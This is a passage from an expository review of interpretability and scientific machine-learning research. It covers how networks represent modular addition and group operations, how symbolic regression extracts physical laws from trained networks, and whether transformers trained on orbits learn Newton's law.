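They also explained most of the odd shapes that Zhong and colleagues had not. These shapes came from plotting two components with different frequencies. Pairs with the same frequency formed circles.

### How much the template rules out

Part of this template may be too loose to reveal much about any particular network. Its central theorem is that units are active only on approximate cosets or combinations of them, but McCracken and colleagues concede in an appendix that any cosine satisfies it. They attribute the short proof to their "very powerful definition". An approximate coset can be any length, even the whole clock face, so the theorem adds little to the observation that the units compute cosines.

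The idea also calls for some caution because the researchers widened their definition after seeing the results. They first expected networks to use the exact Chinese remainder theorem when n has suitable factors, but many networks learned only one frequency of the right kind, alongside others that matched no exact coset. The wider definition includes those other frequencies.

But the observation about cosines and the logarithmic count could both have turned out false, and the count does fail for one kind of network. MLPs with a single hidden layer and no trainable table for converting the inputs learn all the available frequencies (29 for n = 59). Adding either a layer or a trainable table reduces the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues limit their claim accordingly and say they do not know why the change occurs.

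The template cannot distinguish one procedure from another, because it was built to cover both clocks and pizzas. The pizza formula predicts which questions a network with one circle will get wrong, and Zhong and colleagues confirmed this, but the template makes no such prediction. The template is better seen as a description of what the networks have in common than as a replacement for the more detailed formulae, especially since a loose enough matching rule can pair any network with any algorithm.

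McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that networks will learn approximate cosets for every group. They tested only modular addition. For permutations, they relied on the work of Stander and colleagues, but the coset account on its own had failed Wu and colleagues' test in that case.

### Later evidence

A few months later, the same five researchers and two others returned to clocks and pizzas in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), which looked at all the units with one frequency together. They proved that what these units jointly encode depends on the shifts s and t. If the two shifts are equal in every unit, the units encode only two numbers, the horizontal and vertical positions of the pizza's average, which fill a disc. If the shifts are independent, the units encode the positions of a and b separately, which form a torus,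 the surface of a ring doughnut. Both shapes differ from the clock's circle.

In 703 trained networks with one hidden layer, the shifts were nearly always close to equal in both kinds of transformer, including the kind that was supposed to produce clocks. The researchers also downloaded the pizza and clock networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. Both networks formed discs, with two components explaining more than 99% of the variation within a frequency. MLPs that received a and b side by side formed a torus instead. The two kinds of transformer remained nearly identical in networks of up to three layers, with 100 seeds for each design.

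This is good evidence that the clock networks begin by averaging, as the pizza networks do. It doesn't explain everything Zhong and colleagues measured, since the scores of the two published networks still depend on a − b to very different degrees. The claim of universality has also become looser again, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the disc and the torus as the same solution by suggesting that networks learn either one universal shape or a flattened version of it.

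Cosines also appear in *diffusion models*, a very different kind of network that generates images by gradually removing noise. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained one to do modular addition with pictures of numbers. The model learned periodic features and combined them through trigonometric identities.

In the most demanding test so far, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026, *Grokking as a Subspace Search*) use a group's multiplication table to predict, before training, which sets of representations are sufficient. A sufficient set must distinguish every operation from every other, and the network must use each representation in the set in full. For S₅, the two smallest solutions are single representations, each occupying 16 of the 120 available dimensions.

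Jeong and colleagues trained 20 networks on S₅ with different seeds, each on 40% of the questions. All had memorised the training examples by step 400, but the median network took 64,050 steps to answer new questions correctly. By the end of training, the median network had about 90% of its input table, measured by squared size, within one of the two predicted solutions, compared with 13% expected by chance. In eight of the 20 networks, this share stayed between 33% and 57%, but they still answered every question correctly.

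Confining networks to the predicted solution from the start cut the median number of steps from 64,050 to 150. Networks confined to 16 randomly chosen dimensions could not learn even the training examples. The researchers also calculated the maximum accuracy of a network with only insufficient representations. For example, a network that can tell only whether each S₅ rearrangement is even or odd can be right at most 1/60 of the time. In 163 experiments on 17 groups, no network exceeded its limit.

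All 20 networks learned the same one of the two smallest solutions, and Jeong and colleagues could not explain why. That solution is the representation behind the coset circuits, and the reason may be that Wu and colleagues calculated a smaller number of units for it. Starting the weights slightly closer to the other solution was enough to switch the result.

No such agreement is possible for modular addition with a prime n. Multiplying every number by the same constant leaves the task unchanged but turns one frequency into another, so nothing in the task favours 16 over 43. Which frequencies a network learns can depend only on accidents of training, such as the starting weights and the choice of examples. In S₅, no relabelling that preserves the task turns one of the two solutions into the other, so the task itself can favour one.

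## Equations recovered from networks trained on physical data

Researchers knew the exact rule for modular addition beforehand, but in the sciences, measurements are noisy, the law may be unknown, and it usually contains constants that researchers must also find. They have mostly dealt with this by designing a network so that one part represents a physical quantity, such as the force between two particles, and then looking for an equation that reproduces that part alone.

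### Searching for an equation

Symbolic regression treats an equation as a tree. In the tree for 6x, the multiplication sign is at the top, with one branch to the 6 and another to the x. There are far too many trees to try them all, so PySR uses a search modelled on evolution. Tan and colleagues, whose program SymTorch applies PySR to parts of neural networks, describe the steps:

1. Create several populations of equations.
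2. Pick a few equations at random from one population and compare their accuracy and length. The best one usually wins.
3. Copy the winner and change the copy, by replacing, adding or removing a symbol, or by swapping a branch with another equation.
4. After many rounds, simplify the equations (x + x + x becomes 3x), adjust their constants to fit the data better, and move some of them to other populations.

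PySR then gives a score to the most accurate equation of each length:

score = ln(error of the next shorter equation ÷ error of this equation) ÷ number of symbols added

The highest-scoring equation, the one whose extra symbols reduce the error most, is not always the true one. Tan and colleagues asked a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to multiply three-digit numbers, and searched for an equation that matched its answers. The highest-scoring equation was x₀x₁ + x₁/(1.66 − 31.3·sin x₀). The correct one, x₀x₁, was among the candidates but scored lower. The longer equation may well describe the model better, since the model makes mistakes, but its sine term has nothing to do with multiplication.

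The search also slows down sharply as the number of variables grows. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, explain how a network can help. Suppose a quantity equals f(g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(x₁₀₀)), with a billion candidate equations for f and a billion for g. Searching for both at once means considering 10¹⁸ combinations, while two separate searches need only 2 × 10⁹ candidates. The data alone do not allow separate searches, because they contain the inputs and the final result but not the values of g. If a network has one part for g and another for f, researchers can train it on the final results, record each part's inputs and outputs, and then fit equations to these records, a step called symbolic distillation.

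### Messages between particles

Cranmer and colleagues first tried this on simulated particles whose force laws they knew. They used a graph neural network, which represents objects as points and their interactions as links between the points. It works in three steps:

1. For each pair of particles, one part of the network takes their properties, such as position and mass, and outputs a list of numbers called a message.
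2. The network adds up all the messages sent to each particle.
3. A second part takes this sum, along with the particle's own properties, and outputs the particle's acceleration.

Training only compares the predicted accelerations with the correct ones, so nothing requires the messages to be forces. A force in two dimensions needs two numbers, but a network with 100 numbers per message can spread the force across all of them. Cranmer and colleagues tried three ways to prevent this. The first limited each message to as many numbers as there were dimensions. The second penalized large messages, which pushes unneeded numbers towards zero. The third added random noise to the messages, along with a penalty that discourages the network from using more numbers than it needs.

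They then took the number that varied most and searched for an equation that reproduced it. These are some of the candidates for a force that weakens as 1/r in two dimensions, where r is the distance between the particles, Δx and Δy are its horizontal and vertical parts, and m₂ is the mass of the particle that exerts the force:

| Length | Equation | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −15.6·m₂·Δx/r² | 7.93 | 0.68 |
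| 12 | (Δy − 15.6·m₂·Δx)/r² | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| 14 | (10.7·Δy − 15.5·m₂·Δx)/r² | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| 16 | (4.59·m₂·Δy − 15.5·m₂·Δx)/r² | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 18 | (4.55·m₂·Δy − 15.5·m₂·Δx)/r² − 0.238 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The selected equation has length 16 and the right form. Dividing Δx by r² gives a force that weakens as 1/r, because Δx grows with the distance.

Cranmer and colleagues tested each type of network on four forces (1/r, 1/r², springs and electric charges) in two and three dimensions. They recovered the law in all eight cases when they limited the length of the messages, in six with the penalty on size, in four with the noise, and in none when the messages were unrestricted. Yet the unrestricted networks predicted accelerations about as well as the best of the others. For springs in two dimensions, their error was 0.047, compared with 0.046 for short messages and 0.045 for the size penalty.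 A network can therefore be accurate even when symbolic regression can't recover the law from any part of it.

Tan and colleagues repeated the two-dimensional experiments in 2026 and added another method, which gradually switches off the numbers that vary least. The new method recovered the correct form for all four forces, although some equations had small stray constants or lacked Δx or Δy.

### One law in many mixtures

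In the winning equation, Δx and Δy have the coefficients −15.5 and 4.59, although the real force treats both directions alike. Cranmer and colleagues explain why. Let f₁ and f₂ be the true forces on a particle from two neighbours, e₁ and e₂ the messages, and φ the second part of the network. Ignoring mass, a network that is right for any number of neighbours must satisfy:

- with one neighbour, φ(e₁) = f₁ or φ(e₂) = f₂
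- with both, φ(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂ = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂)

So φ must be linear. If a message has as many numbers as the force has dimensions, φ can also be inverted, so the messages are a linear transformation of the forces. One network might send the horizontal and vertical parts of the force, and another might send their sum and difference, which φ would convert back. The derivation assumes that the network works for any number of particles. This is plausible because the networks in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), a forerunner of this work, generalised to systems with more bodies than they had trained on.

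This freedom is a weight symmetry, like the one MIPS removes from recurrent networks before turning them into code. The coefficients of Δx and Δy depend on the network, while the dependence on distance comes from the domain.

Mass adds a further ambiguity. Tan and colleagues point out that the first part of the network can calculate accelerations instead of forces, and the second part can then pass on their sum. This is why their equations for the 1/r and 1/r² forces do not contain the mass of the particle the force acts on. Someone who knows that force equals mass times acceleration can put the mass back, but both versions give the same predictions, so the network's accuracy can't be used to choose between them.

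Equations are even harder to recognise when a network also has to find its own variables. Tan and colleagues simulated the Lorenz system, three linked equations that produce chaotic motion, and mixed its three variables at random into ten measurements. Their network compressed the ten back into three and learned how these change over time. The extracted equations looked quite different from Lorenz's, partly because any linear mixture of the variables would work equally well. But Lorenz's equations multiply at most two variables together, and mixing the variables linearly cannot raise that number. Two of the extracted equations contain products of three variables, so they must be approximations.

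The equations were still useful approximations. They predicted 200 new trajectories better than the network they came from, but did worse on the held-out half of the trajectory used for training, with a mean squared error of 15.7 against the network's 8.2.

### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues also applied their method to a problem with no known equation. Dark matter makes up about 85% of all matter and gathers in clumps called halos. Using data from a detailed simulation, they trained a network to predict how far the density of matter at each of 215,854 halos exceeds the average. Only one of the 100 numbers in its messages varied appreciably, and symbolic regression led to this formula:

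excess density = C₁ + e/(C₂ + C₃M), where e = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆dⱼ)^C₇)

Here M is the mass of the halo, and the sum covers all its neighbours, each with mass Mⱼ and distance dⱼ. Cranmer and colleagues then refitted the constants C₁ to C₇ to the data to remove errors that had built up during extraction. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

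The new formula is more similar to the hand-designed one than it looks. The fitted value of C₇ is about 20, so a neighbour counts almost fully up to a certain distance and hardly at all beyond it. The hand-designed formula also adds up the mass within a set distance. The new formula has seven adjustable constants and the hand-designed one has three, so some of the improvement may come from the extra four.

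The more striking result came from a second network, trained without the densest 20% of halos. It led to a formula of the same form, which Cranmer and colleagues then tested on the halos they had left out:

| | Error on the training halos | Error on the excluded halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The network fits the training data better than the formula does, but on the denser halos excluded from training, its error more than doubles while the formula's barely rises. The formula must therefore disagree with the network on many of those halos, and its advantage there comes from something the extraction added, most likely the preference for short equations. This result comes from one dataset, divided in one way, so it does not show that short formulas usually generalise better.

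### Gravity in the solar system

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, studied the solar system instead of simulated particles. They took the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) from a NASA service. They trained a network on 30 years of motion to infer both the masses and the force.

They built a good deal of physics into the network:

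- **Newton's second law.** The network divides the total force on each body by a trainable number, which plays the role of its mass.
- **Newton's third law.** It calculates one force for each pair of bodies and applies it to both, in opposite directions.
- **Symmetry.** It receives only the separations between bodies, and training rotates the whole system at random so that no direction is special.
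- **Scale.** It works with the logarithm of distance and produces the logarithm of force. A power law such as 1/r² then becomes a straight line, which is easy to learn.

The network still had to learn how the force depends on distance and the two masses. PySR tested more than a hundred million equations against the forces the network calculated. The highest-scoring equation had the form of Newton's law of gravitation, with the force proportional to both masses and to 1/r².

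Lemos and colleagues then replaced the part of the network that calculated the force with this equation, and trained the masses again. The average error in the masses fell from about 9.1% to 1.6%. The remaining errors were largest for bodies that hardly affect the others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. The orbits predicted with the new masses were as accurate as those from Newton's law with the true masses, and much more accurate than the original network's.

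The result shows that a network trained on realistic data can yield a known law when its design already contains most of the theory. Networks with less built-in theory may fail to do so. Tan and colleagues cite a transformer that predicted planetary orbits accurately but implied different laws of gravity for different samples.

### Nuclear binding energies

Newton's law is almost exact for the solar system, but many scientific formulas are only rough. One gives the binding energy of an atomic nucleus, which is the energy needed to break it into separate protons and neutrons. For Z protons and N neutrons, with A = Z + N, the standard formula from 1935 is:

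binding energy = a₁A − a₂A^(2/3) − a₃Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) − a₄(N − Z)²/A + pairing term

The first term grows with the volume of the nucleus. The next three correct for its surface, the repulsion between protons, and unequal numbers of protons and neutrons. The pairing term is positive if Z and N are both even, negative if both are odd, and zero otherwise.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained networks on 3,363 nuclei. The networks received proton and neutron numbers as arbitrary labels, as in modular addition, but learned to arrange them in order along a helix, with even and odd numbers separated. Stretching the helix changed the predictions much as the volume term does, and widening it acted like the term for unequal numbers of protons and neutrons. In the last hidden layer, the researchers found patterns that closely resemble the volume term, the pairing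 term and a later correction for "magic numbers" of protons or neutrons, which make a nucleus especially stable.

This is good evidence that the networks learned real features of nuclei, but Kitouni and colleagues found these patterns by comparing the activity with terms physicists already knew. The helix partly reflects the training procedure. Networks trained without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, still placed the numbers in a continuous order but not in a helix.

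They also used PySR to fit equations to two of the patterns in the last hidden layer, and combined these into a new formula:

binding energy = a(−0.09 + 10⁻⁶Z²)[A + 2.5·sin(0.25 − 0.13N + 0.2Z)] + b·0.97^N + c

The fitted values of a, b and c are about −88,063, −171,332 and 95,815 keV (thousands of electronvolts). The typical error is around 4,600 keV, compared with 8,000 keV for the standard formula on the same data. But the new formula has ten constants, twice as many as the standard one, and Kitouni and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to interpret. The new formula also has no pairing term, even though the network had learned about pairing.

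The formula also fails badly for the lightest nuclei, so its lower average error does not make it a better theory of the nucleus. It comes within 1% of the measured energy for lead-208, but for heavy hydrogen, which has one proton and one neutron, it gives about −48,000 keV instead of 2,200 keV.

### Networks that can be written as equations

Another approach is to build the whole network from functions that people can read. *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs, in which each connection applies a curve to its input instead of multiplying it by a weight. Training changes the shapes of the curves, and the units mostly add the results. A KAN can calculate the distance √(x² + y²), for example, with two curves that square x and y, a unit that adds the squares, and a third curve that takes the square root. Anyone who recognises the three curves can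 write down the formula. Liu and colleagues used KANs to rediscover laws in one example from mathematics and one from physics.

Bagrow and Bongard (2025), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, note that a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) trained for accuracy may learn curves that no simple function matches, so they mix familiar functions into the network during training. Replacing the learned curves with familiar functions after training usually reduces accuracy. In a comparison on eight noise-free problems, Gao, Yi and Sun (2026), in *MorphingNet*, found that this replacement roughly tripled a KAN's typical error, from 0.0049 to 0.015.

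MorphingNet, which Gao and colleagues released in October 2026, avoids this loss because each of its units is already an explicit formula with adjustable constants. Changing those constants can gradually turn an exponential into a wave, or a power law into a logarithm, so training can adjust the type of function as well as its size. The trained network can be written out as an exact but long formula. A second stage shortens it by substituting familiar functions and deleting terms, as long as the error stays within a set limit. In one case, a formula with 519 constants and 50 inputs became 0.796·e^(z₂)·sin z₁, where z₁ and z₂ are weighted sums that involve only four of the inputs.

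Gao and colleagues tested MorphingNet on 130 SRBench problems with known formulas. SRBench is a standard benchmark. At the three lower noise levels, MorphingNet explained more than 99.9% of the variation on 96–97% of the problems, while the best earlier method did so on 88%. At the highest noise level, its lead narrowed to 70% versus 68%.

A highly accurate formula can still be the wrong one, so Gao and colleagues also checked the formulas directly on a separate set of problems. The second stage recovered the true formula in 96 of the 104 cases where its list of familiar functions included all the ones needed. In another 34 cases, the true formula included a function that was not on the list, and the method found only close approximations. They also warn that a formula may differ greatly from the true one outside the range of the data.

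### Whether the raw data would have been enough

MorphingNet learns formulas directly from data, without first training an ordinary network. If direct methods work this well, distillation may be unnecessary.

As a comparison, Cranmer and colleagues gave the raw data on six particles to a symbolic regression program, Eureqa, without using a network. Its equation for the acceleration of particle 2 fitted badly and did not contain any masses or even the position of particle 2. But Eureqa also wasn't told to look for a force between each pair of particles and add up the results. Its failure shows that this pairwise structure matters, but not that a network is the only way to supply it.

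Lemos and colleagues argue that searching directly for the solar system's equations would take orders of magnitude longer than training a network first, because an evolutionary search over equations needs much more computation than training does. Training also works well for continuous quantities such as the masses, which it can adjust along with the network's weights. Networks can also help when data are scarce. Tan and colleagues trained networks on ten measurements each of a cooling object, a travelling wave and a damped oscillator, and included each system's governing equation in the training. The networks could then generate as many extra data points as PySR needed to find the exact solution. This method requires a known law, so it finds a solution to that law rather than the law itself.

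Kitouni and colleagues report that direct regression on the nuclear data gave considerably worse predictions than their formula for the same number of constants. The most detailed comparison is less favourable. Yao, Reuter and Xu (2026), in *Graph Symbolic Distillation*, published in November 2026, automated the whole process for materials and molecules. Their program searches for a suitable design of graph network, trains it, replaces each of its parts with equations, and then removes terms until a compact formula remains. These were the typical errors on two of their three tasks:

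| Task | Compact formula from the network | Direct symbolic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Energy released when a molecule dissolves in water (kcal/mol) | 1.81 | 1.87 |
| Energy of binding to a metal surface (eV) | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The compact formulas are barely more accurate, although the networks had learned much more. On the second task, the final compression raised the error from 0.21 to 0.66 eV. A longer version had a test error of 0.27 eV, but it had 801 coefficients. The task seems to have no formula that is both short and accurate, at least with the functions and inputs that Yao and colleagues used.

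Distillation did have some advantages over direct regression. For the molecules in water, direct regression relied on summary measures that experts had designed, while the network started from basic facts about atoms and bonds. For metal surfaces, direct regression used averages over all the atoms, which don't show which atoms touch each other. The distilled formula was more accurate than the directly fitted one for 56 of the 88 molecules attached at three or more points, but for only 231 of the 471 attached at two.

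The third task was to predict how strain affects the band gap of a crystal used in solar cells, which determines what light the crystal absorbs. A compact formula did this with an error of 0.016 eV. One of its two main terms depends on the lengths of the bonds between lead and iodine atoms, and the other on their tilt. Both terms have a clear physical meaning, which makes this the easiest of the three results to interpret.

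### Whether separate networks give the same equation

Two of the studies allow a direct comparison, because Tan and colleagues generated their data with Cranmer and colleagues' code. For springs in two dimensions, the equations from the two studies can be rearranged, leaving out small constants, as:

- (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)·(1 − 1/r), from a network with a penalty on message size
- −(1.86Δx + 0.89Δy)·(1 − 1/r), from a network with two numbers per message

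The first bracket differs between the two equations, as the derivation predicts. The second is the same in both and describes a spring that pulls when it is longer than 1 and pushes when it is shorter. Two networks with different weights, designs and training methods had learned the same law, and their equations differ by a linear transformation.

The two studies agree less in other cases. With noisy messages in two dimensions, Cranmer and colleagues recovered the 1/r force but not the 1/r² force, and Tan and colleagues found the reverse. With unrestricted messages, Cranmer's group recovered nothing, while Tan's group found the correct form in four of the eight messages they examined. Tan's networks had an extra hidden layer, so these differences may not be due only to chance. Neither study gives a success rate across runs with different seeds.

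The two dark-matter networks are encouraging because both led to an equation of the same form, even though the second was trained without a fifth of the halos. The seven constants also agree to within 5%, but Cranmer and colleagues fitted them to the data rather than taking them from the networks, so only the shared form is evidence about what the networks learned.

Lemos and colleagues trained their network with ten seeds, restarting any run that got stuck with a large error, and used the ten runs to estimate the uncertainty in the masses. They also searched for equations across different starting weights. Newton's law ranked first, but they did not report how many of the networks would have produced it individually. Kitouni and colleagues used three seeds for each split of the data to measure how the networks ordered the numbers and separated odd from even. They published only one formula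 for the binding energy.

When a KAN is retrained, the formula recovered from it can change with the seed, the width of the network or other settings. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) treats this as a basic problem. The usual method replaces each learned curve with a symbolic function without regard to the rest of the network. Over a short range, several functions may fit a curve almost equally well, and a wrong choice in one layer distorts the inputs to the next.

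Work on the newest methods has not established whether repeated runs produce the same formula. Yao and colleagues ran their search for a network design with three seeds but extracted formulas only from the best result for each task. Gao and colleagues repeated the SRBench tests on ten random splits of the data, and the share of problems solved varied by only one to three percentage points. They do not report whether the ten runs gave the same formula for each problem, and they leave the choice between formulas from different seeds to experts in the field. Their shortening stage is so sensitive to the last digits of its inputs that doing the same calculations in a different order can slightly change the formula.

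## Whether one law holds across related datasets

Scientists usually want a law that covers many related datasets. For example, the force from a stretched spring is F = −kx, where x is how far the spring is stretched and k is its stiffness, which differs from spring to spring.

Suppose a researcher measures three springs at x = 1 and x = 2. The forces are −2 and −4 for the first, −3 and −6 for the second, and −5 and −10 for the third. Fitting F = −kx to all six measurements with a single k gives k ≈ 3.3, which is wrong for every spring. The first spring's measurements alone can't distinguish F = −kx from F = −kˣ, because both fit with k = 2. The second spring's measurements rule out F = −kˣ, since no value of k gives both −3 and −6. Of the two forms, only F = −kx fits all three springs when each has its own k.

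### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Gravity is a stricter case because Newton's law has the same constant everywhere. The force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits had learned this law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next positions. On new solar systems, its R², the share of the variation it explained, was above 0.9999.

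Accurate orbits don't settle the question, since Kepler's ellipses also predict them without any law of force. Vafa and colleagues therefore examined how the network generalises from a small amount of new data. Their method, the inductive bias probe, has four steps:

1. Choose a "state" that contains everything the law depends on. For orbits, this is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
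2. Create many small datasets in which the answers depend only on the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, meaning that its training continues on the new data.
4. Compare the copies' answers to new inputs. If the network relies on the state, two inputs with similar states should get similar answers from each copy, and inputs with different states should usually get different ones.

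They also applied the probe to a simpler problem, a walk along a line of five positions. Starting from position 1, the sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. Each small dataset labels every position 0 or 1 at random, so a network that tracks position should give both sequences the same label. A transformer trained on such walks always chose a legal next move. But on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, it scored only 0.48 for treating sequences that end at the same position alike and 0.68 for distinguishing those that end at different ones. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

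For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of the transformer on 100 examples each. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states, and their answers also often varied between states that were very similar.

The researchers then looked for the force law itself. They fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force, using about 9,000 systems of two bodies, and ran PySR on its predictions. They did this for five random samples of 1,000 predictions, which they called galaxies:

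| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |

None of these formulas contains both masses, and three leave out the distance. For comparison, the researchers built an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state and predicts from the two most similar states in its data. PySR recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the data and search settings were good enough to find it.

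All five samples came from one fine-tuned transformer and one test set, and the inputs didn't identify the sample, so the transformer applied the same function to all five. If that function had a short, accurate formula, PySR should have found it repeatedly, as it did for the oracle. Vafa and colleagues conclude from the five unrelated formulas that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. More likely, no short formula fits the function well, so small differences between the samples determine which poor formula PySR selects.

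The experiment is therefore good evidence that this network did not learn Newton's law in a form it could apply to forces. It can't show whether separately trained networks would agree. PySR also worked only from the network's outputs, so the formulas don't describe the network's weights.

Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on 10 million systems of two bodies with more similar masses. PySR's formula for that transformer's force predictions was m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

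Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that networks trained to predict moves learn which moves are legal next rather than the full state of the board. When researchers fine-tuned these networks to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, the reconstructed board was often wrong but still allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The original training only required predicting moves, which can be done without distinguishing between boards that have the same legal moves.

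Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so the test itself may also have contributed to the poor results. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that such invasive adaptation corrupts the physics a network has already learned.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, like a word in a language model. Each token starts with its own random list of 768 numbers, so two neighbouring bins are initially as unrelated as two at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn during training which bins are close together.

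Liu and colleagues downloaded the trained network and looked for a weighted sum of the 768 numbers that would give each bin's true coordinate. The best sum had an R² of about 0.86, and it turned a circular orbit into four blurred clumps. They argue that the network could not calculate distances reliably from such a poor map, let alone forces. They acknowledge that the network may have stored a better map in a nonlinear form, which seems likely to some extent, given how accurately it predicted positions.

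In smaller experiments with waves, they found that the map improves with more data and gets worse with more bins:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

Here V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Doubling V requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem, but small errors then build up over a long orbit, because the network uses each prediction as input for the next. Eventually the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which made the network less sensitive to its own errors. With the best noise level, these networks predicted orbits more accurately than the best networks that used bins, at every amount of data tested.

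The resulting networks still did not represent forces precisely. That depended on the context length, which is how many past positions the network can see. Liu and colleagues looked for weighted sums of the network's internal activity that matched either the force or the measurements of the orbit's ellipse, such as its length and width:

| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
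|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse to the orbit so far and continue along it, as Kepler would have done. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse but enough for Newton's method. For example, a planet in a circular orbit might have a horizontal coordinate of 0.980 and then, 0.2 time units later, 1.000. Without any force it would continue to 1.020, but it returns to 0.980. Dividing the difference of −0.040 by 0.2² gives an acceleration of about −1, which is the pull of the sun at a distance of 1 in the simulation's units.

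### How much of the law the design supplies

Limiting the network to two positions builds in an important part of Newton's theory, that the next position depends only on the last two. The network then has little left to learn except the acceleration. The design doesn't specify 1/r², so the network must learn how the acceleration depends on distance. Lemos and colleagues built much more into their network by including Newton's second and third laws of motion.

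However, the task was also easier, because Liu and colleagues fixed the sun in one place and gave it the same mass in every simulation. Their networks therefore could not learn how the force depends on mass. The high R² for the force is also less surprising than it looks, because the horizontal and vertical parts of the force are each roughly a weighted sum of three successive positions, as the example shows. A network that holds two of those positions and accurately predicts the third will contain these parts almost automatically. This argument doesn't cover the total strength of the force, which Liu and colleagues also tested, because it is not a weighted sum of positions.

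They also did not extract an equation. Their method can only confirm the presence of a quantity the researcher already has in mind, and they suggest adding symbolic regression to search for unknown laws.

Networks that differed only in context length came to represent different quantities, which suggests that similar networks do not always share a formula. Those with longer contexts represented each orbit as an ellipse, while those with shorter contexts represented the force. Both descriptions are true of these orbits, but an ellipse needs new constants for each orbit, and the force law is the same for all of them. The networks with longer contexts also predicted orbits better, because fitting many points makes them less sensitive to noise. The most accurate network is therefore not always the best place to look for the most general law.

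Another study of context length is harder to interpret. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) trained transformers on sequences from the logistic map, in which each number x is followed by r·x·(1 − x) and r is a constant that can differ between sequences. The generated sequences repeated with the correct period 73.7% of the time with four past values, compared with 24.5% with 255. But 255 values is far longer than the training sequences, and according to the paper, this is not a clean test of context length.

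### One formula fitted to several datasets

A more direct way to find a shared law is to require one from the start, as *Multi-View Symbolic Regression* (Russeil, Olivetti de França and colleagues, 2024) does by adapting symbolic regression. For each candidate formula, the program fits the constants to every dataset separately. It then scores the formula by its largest error on any dataset, so good fits on the others can't offset a poor fit on one.

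For the three springs, F = −kx has a worst error of zero. F = −kˣ fits the third spring best with k ≈ 3.2, which gives forces of −3.2 and −10.3 instead of −5 and −10. The number of free constants also has to be limited, because with two measurements per spring, a formula with two of them, such as F = a + bx², would fit every spring perfectly whether or not it was right.

In one test, Russeil and colleagues generated four datasets from the cubic formula a + bx + cx² + dx³, but set two of the four constants to zero in each. One dataset followed 2 + 2x, for example, and another 2x² + 2x³. When the data had no noise, only a joint search across all four datasets found the cubic, because a search on one dataset returned the simpler formula that fit it.

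They also applied the method to Beer's law in chemistry, which makes the light absorbed by a solution proportional to the concentration x of the dissolved substance. The law holds at low concentrations, but at high ones the measured absorption levels off. From measurements of four substances, the program found:

absorption = log(1 / (μ + e^(−εx)))

The constants μ and ε differ between substances. If μ is zero, the formula reduces to εx, which is Beer's law. Otherwise the absorption levels off at log(1/μ). The formula fits all four substances closely, but the levelling off comes from the limits of the measuring instrument. So a formula that holds across related datasets may still have parts that describe a shared instrument rather than the domain.

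*Class Symbolic Regression* (Tenachi, Ibata and colleagues, 2023) also allows constants that must be the same in every dataset. In its formula for a falling object, ½·9.81·t² + v₀t + z₀, the acceleration of 9.81 is common to all the datasets, while the starting speed v₀ and position z₀ vary. A separate search on each dataset could not tell these two kinds of constant apart.

Tenachi and colleagues' main test involved stellar streams, long trails of stars that follow similar orbits around a galaxy. Within one stream, a star's kinetic energy is a constant minus its gravitational potential, which depends on its position in the galaxy. The constant differs between streams, but the potential follows one formula throughout the galaxy. They simulated 29 streams and searched for this formula 16 times at each noise level. With 1% noise, they never found it from a single stream, but found it in nearly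 half of the searches that used all 29.

With 10% noise, even the joint search failed. The correct formula's R² was only about 0.000001 higher than that of the wrong ones, a difference too small for the program to detect. More datasets can make the right formula easier to identify, but not if the wrong formulas fit all of them almost as well as the right one.

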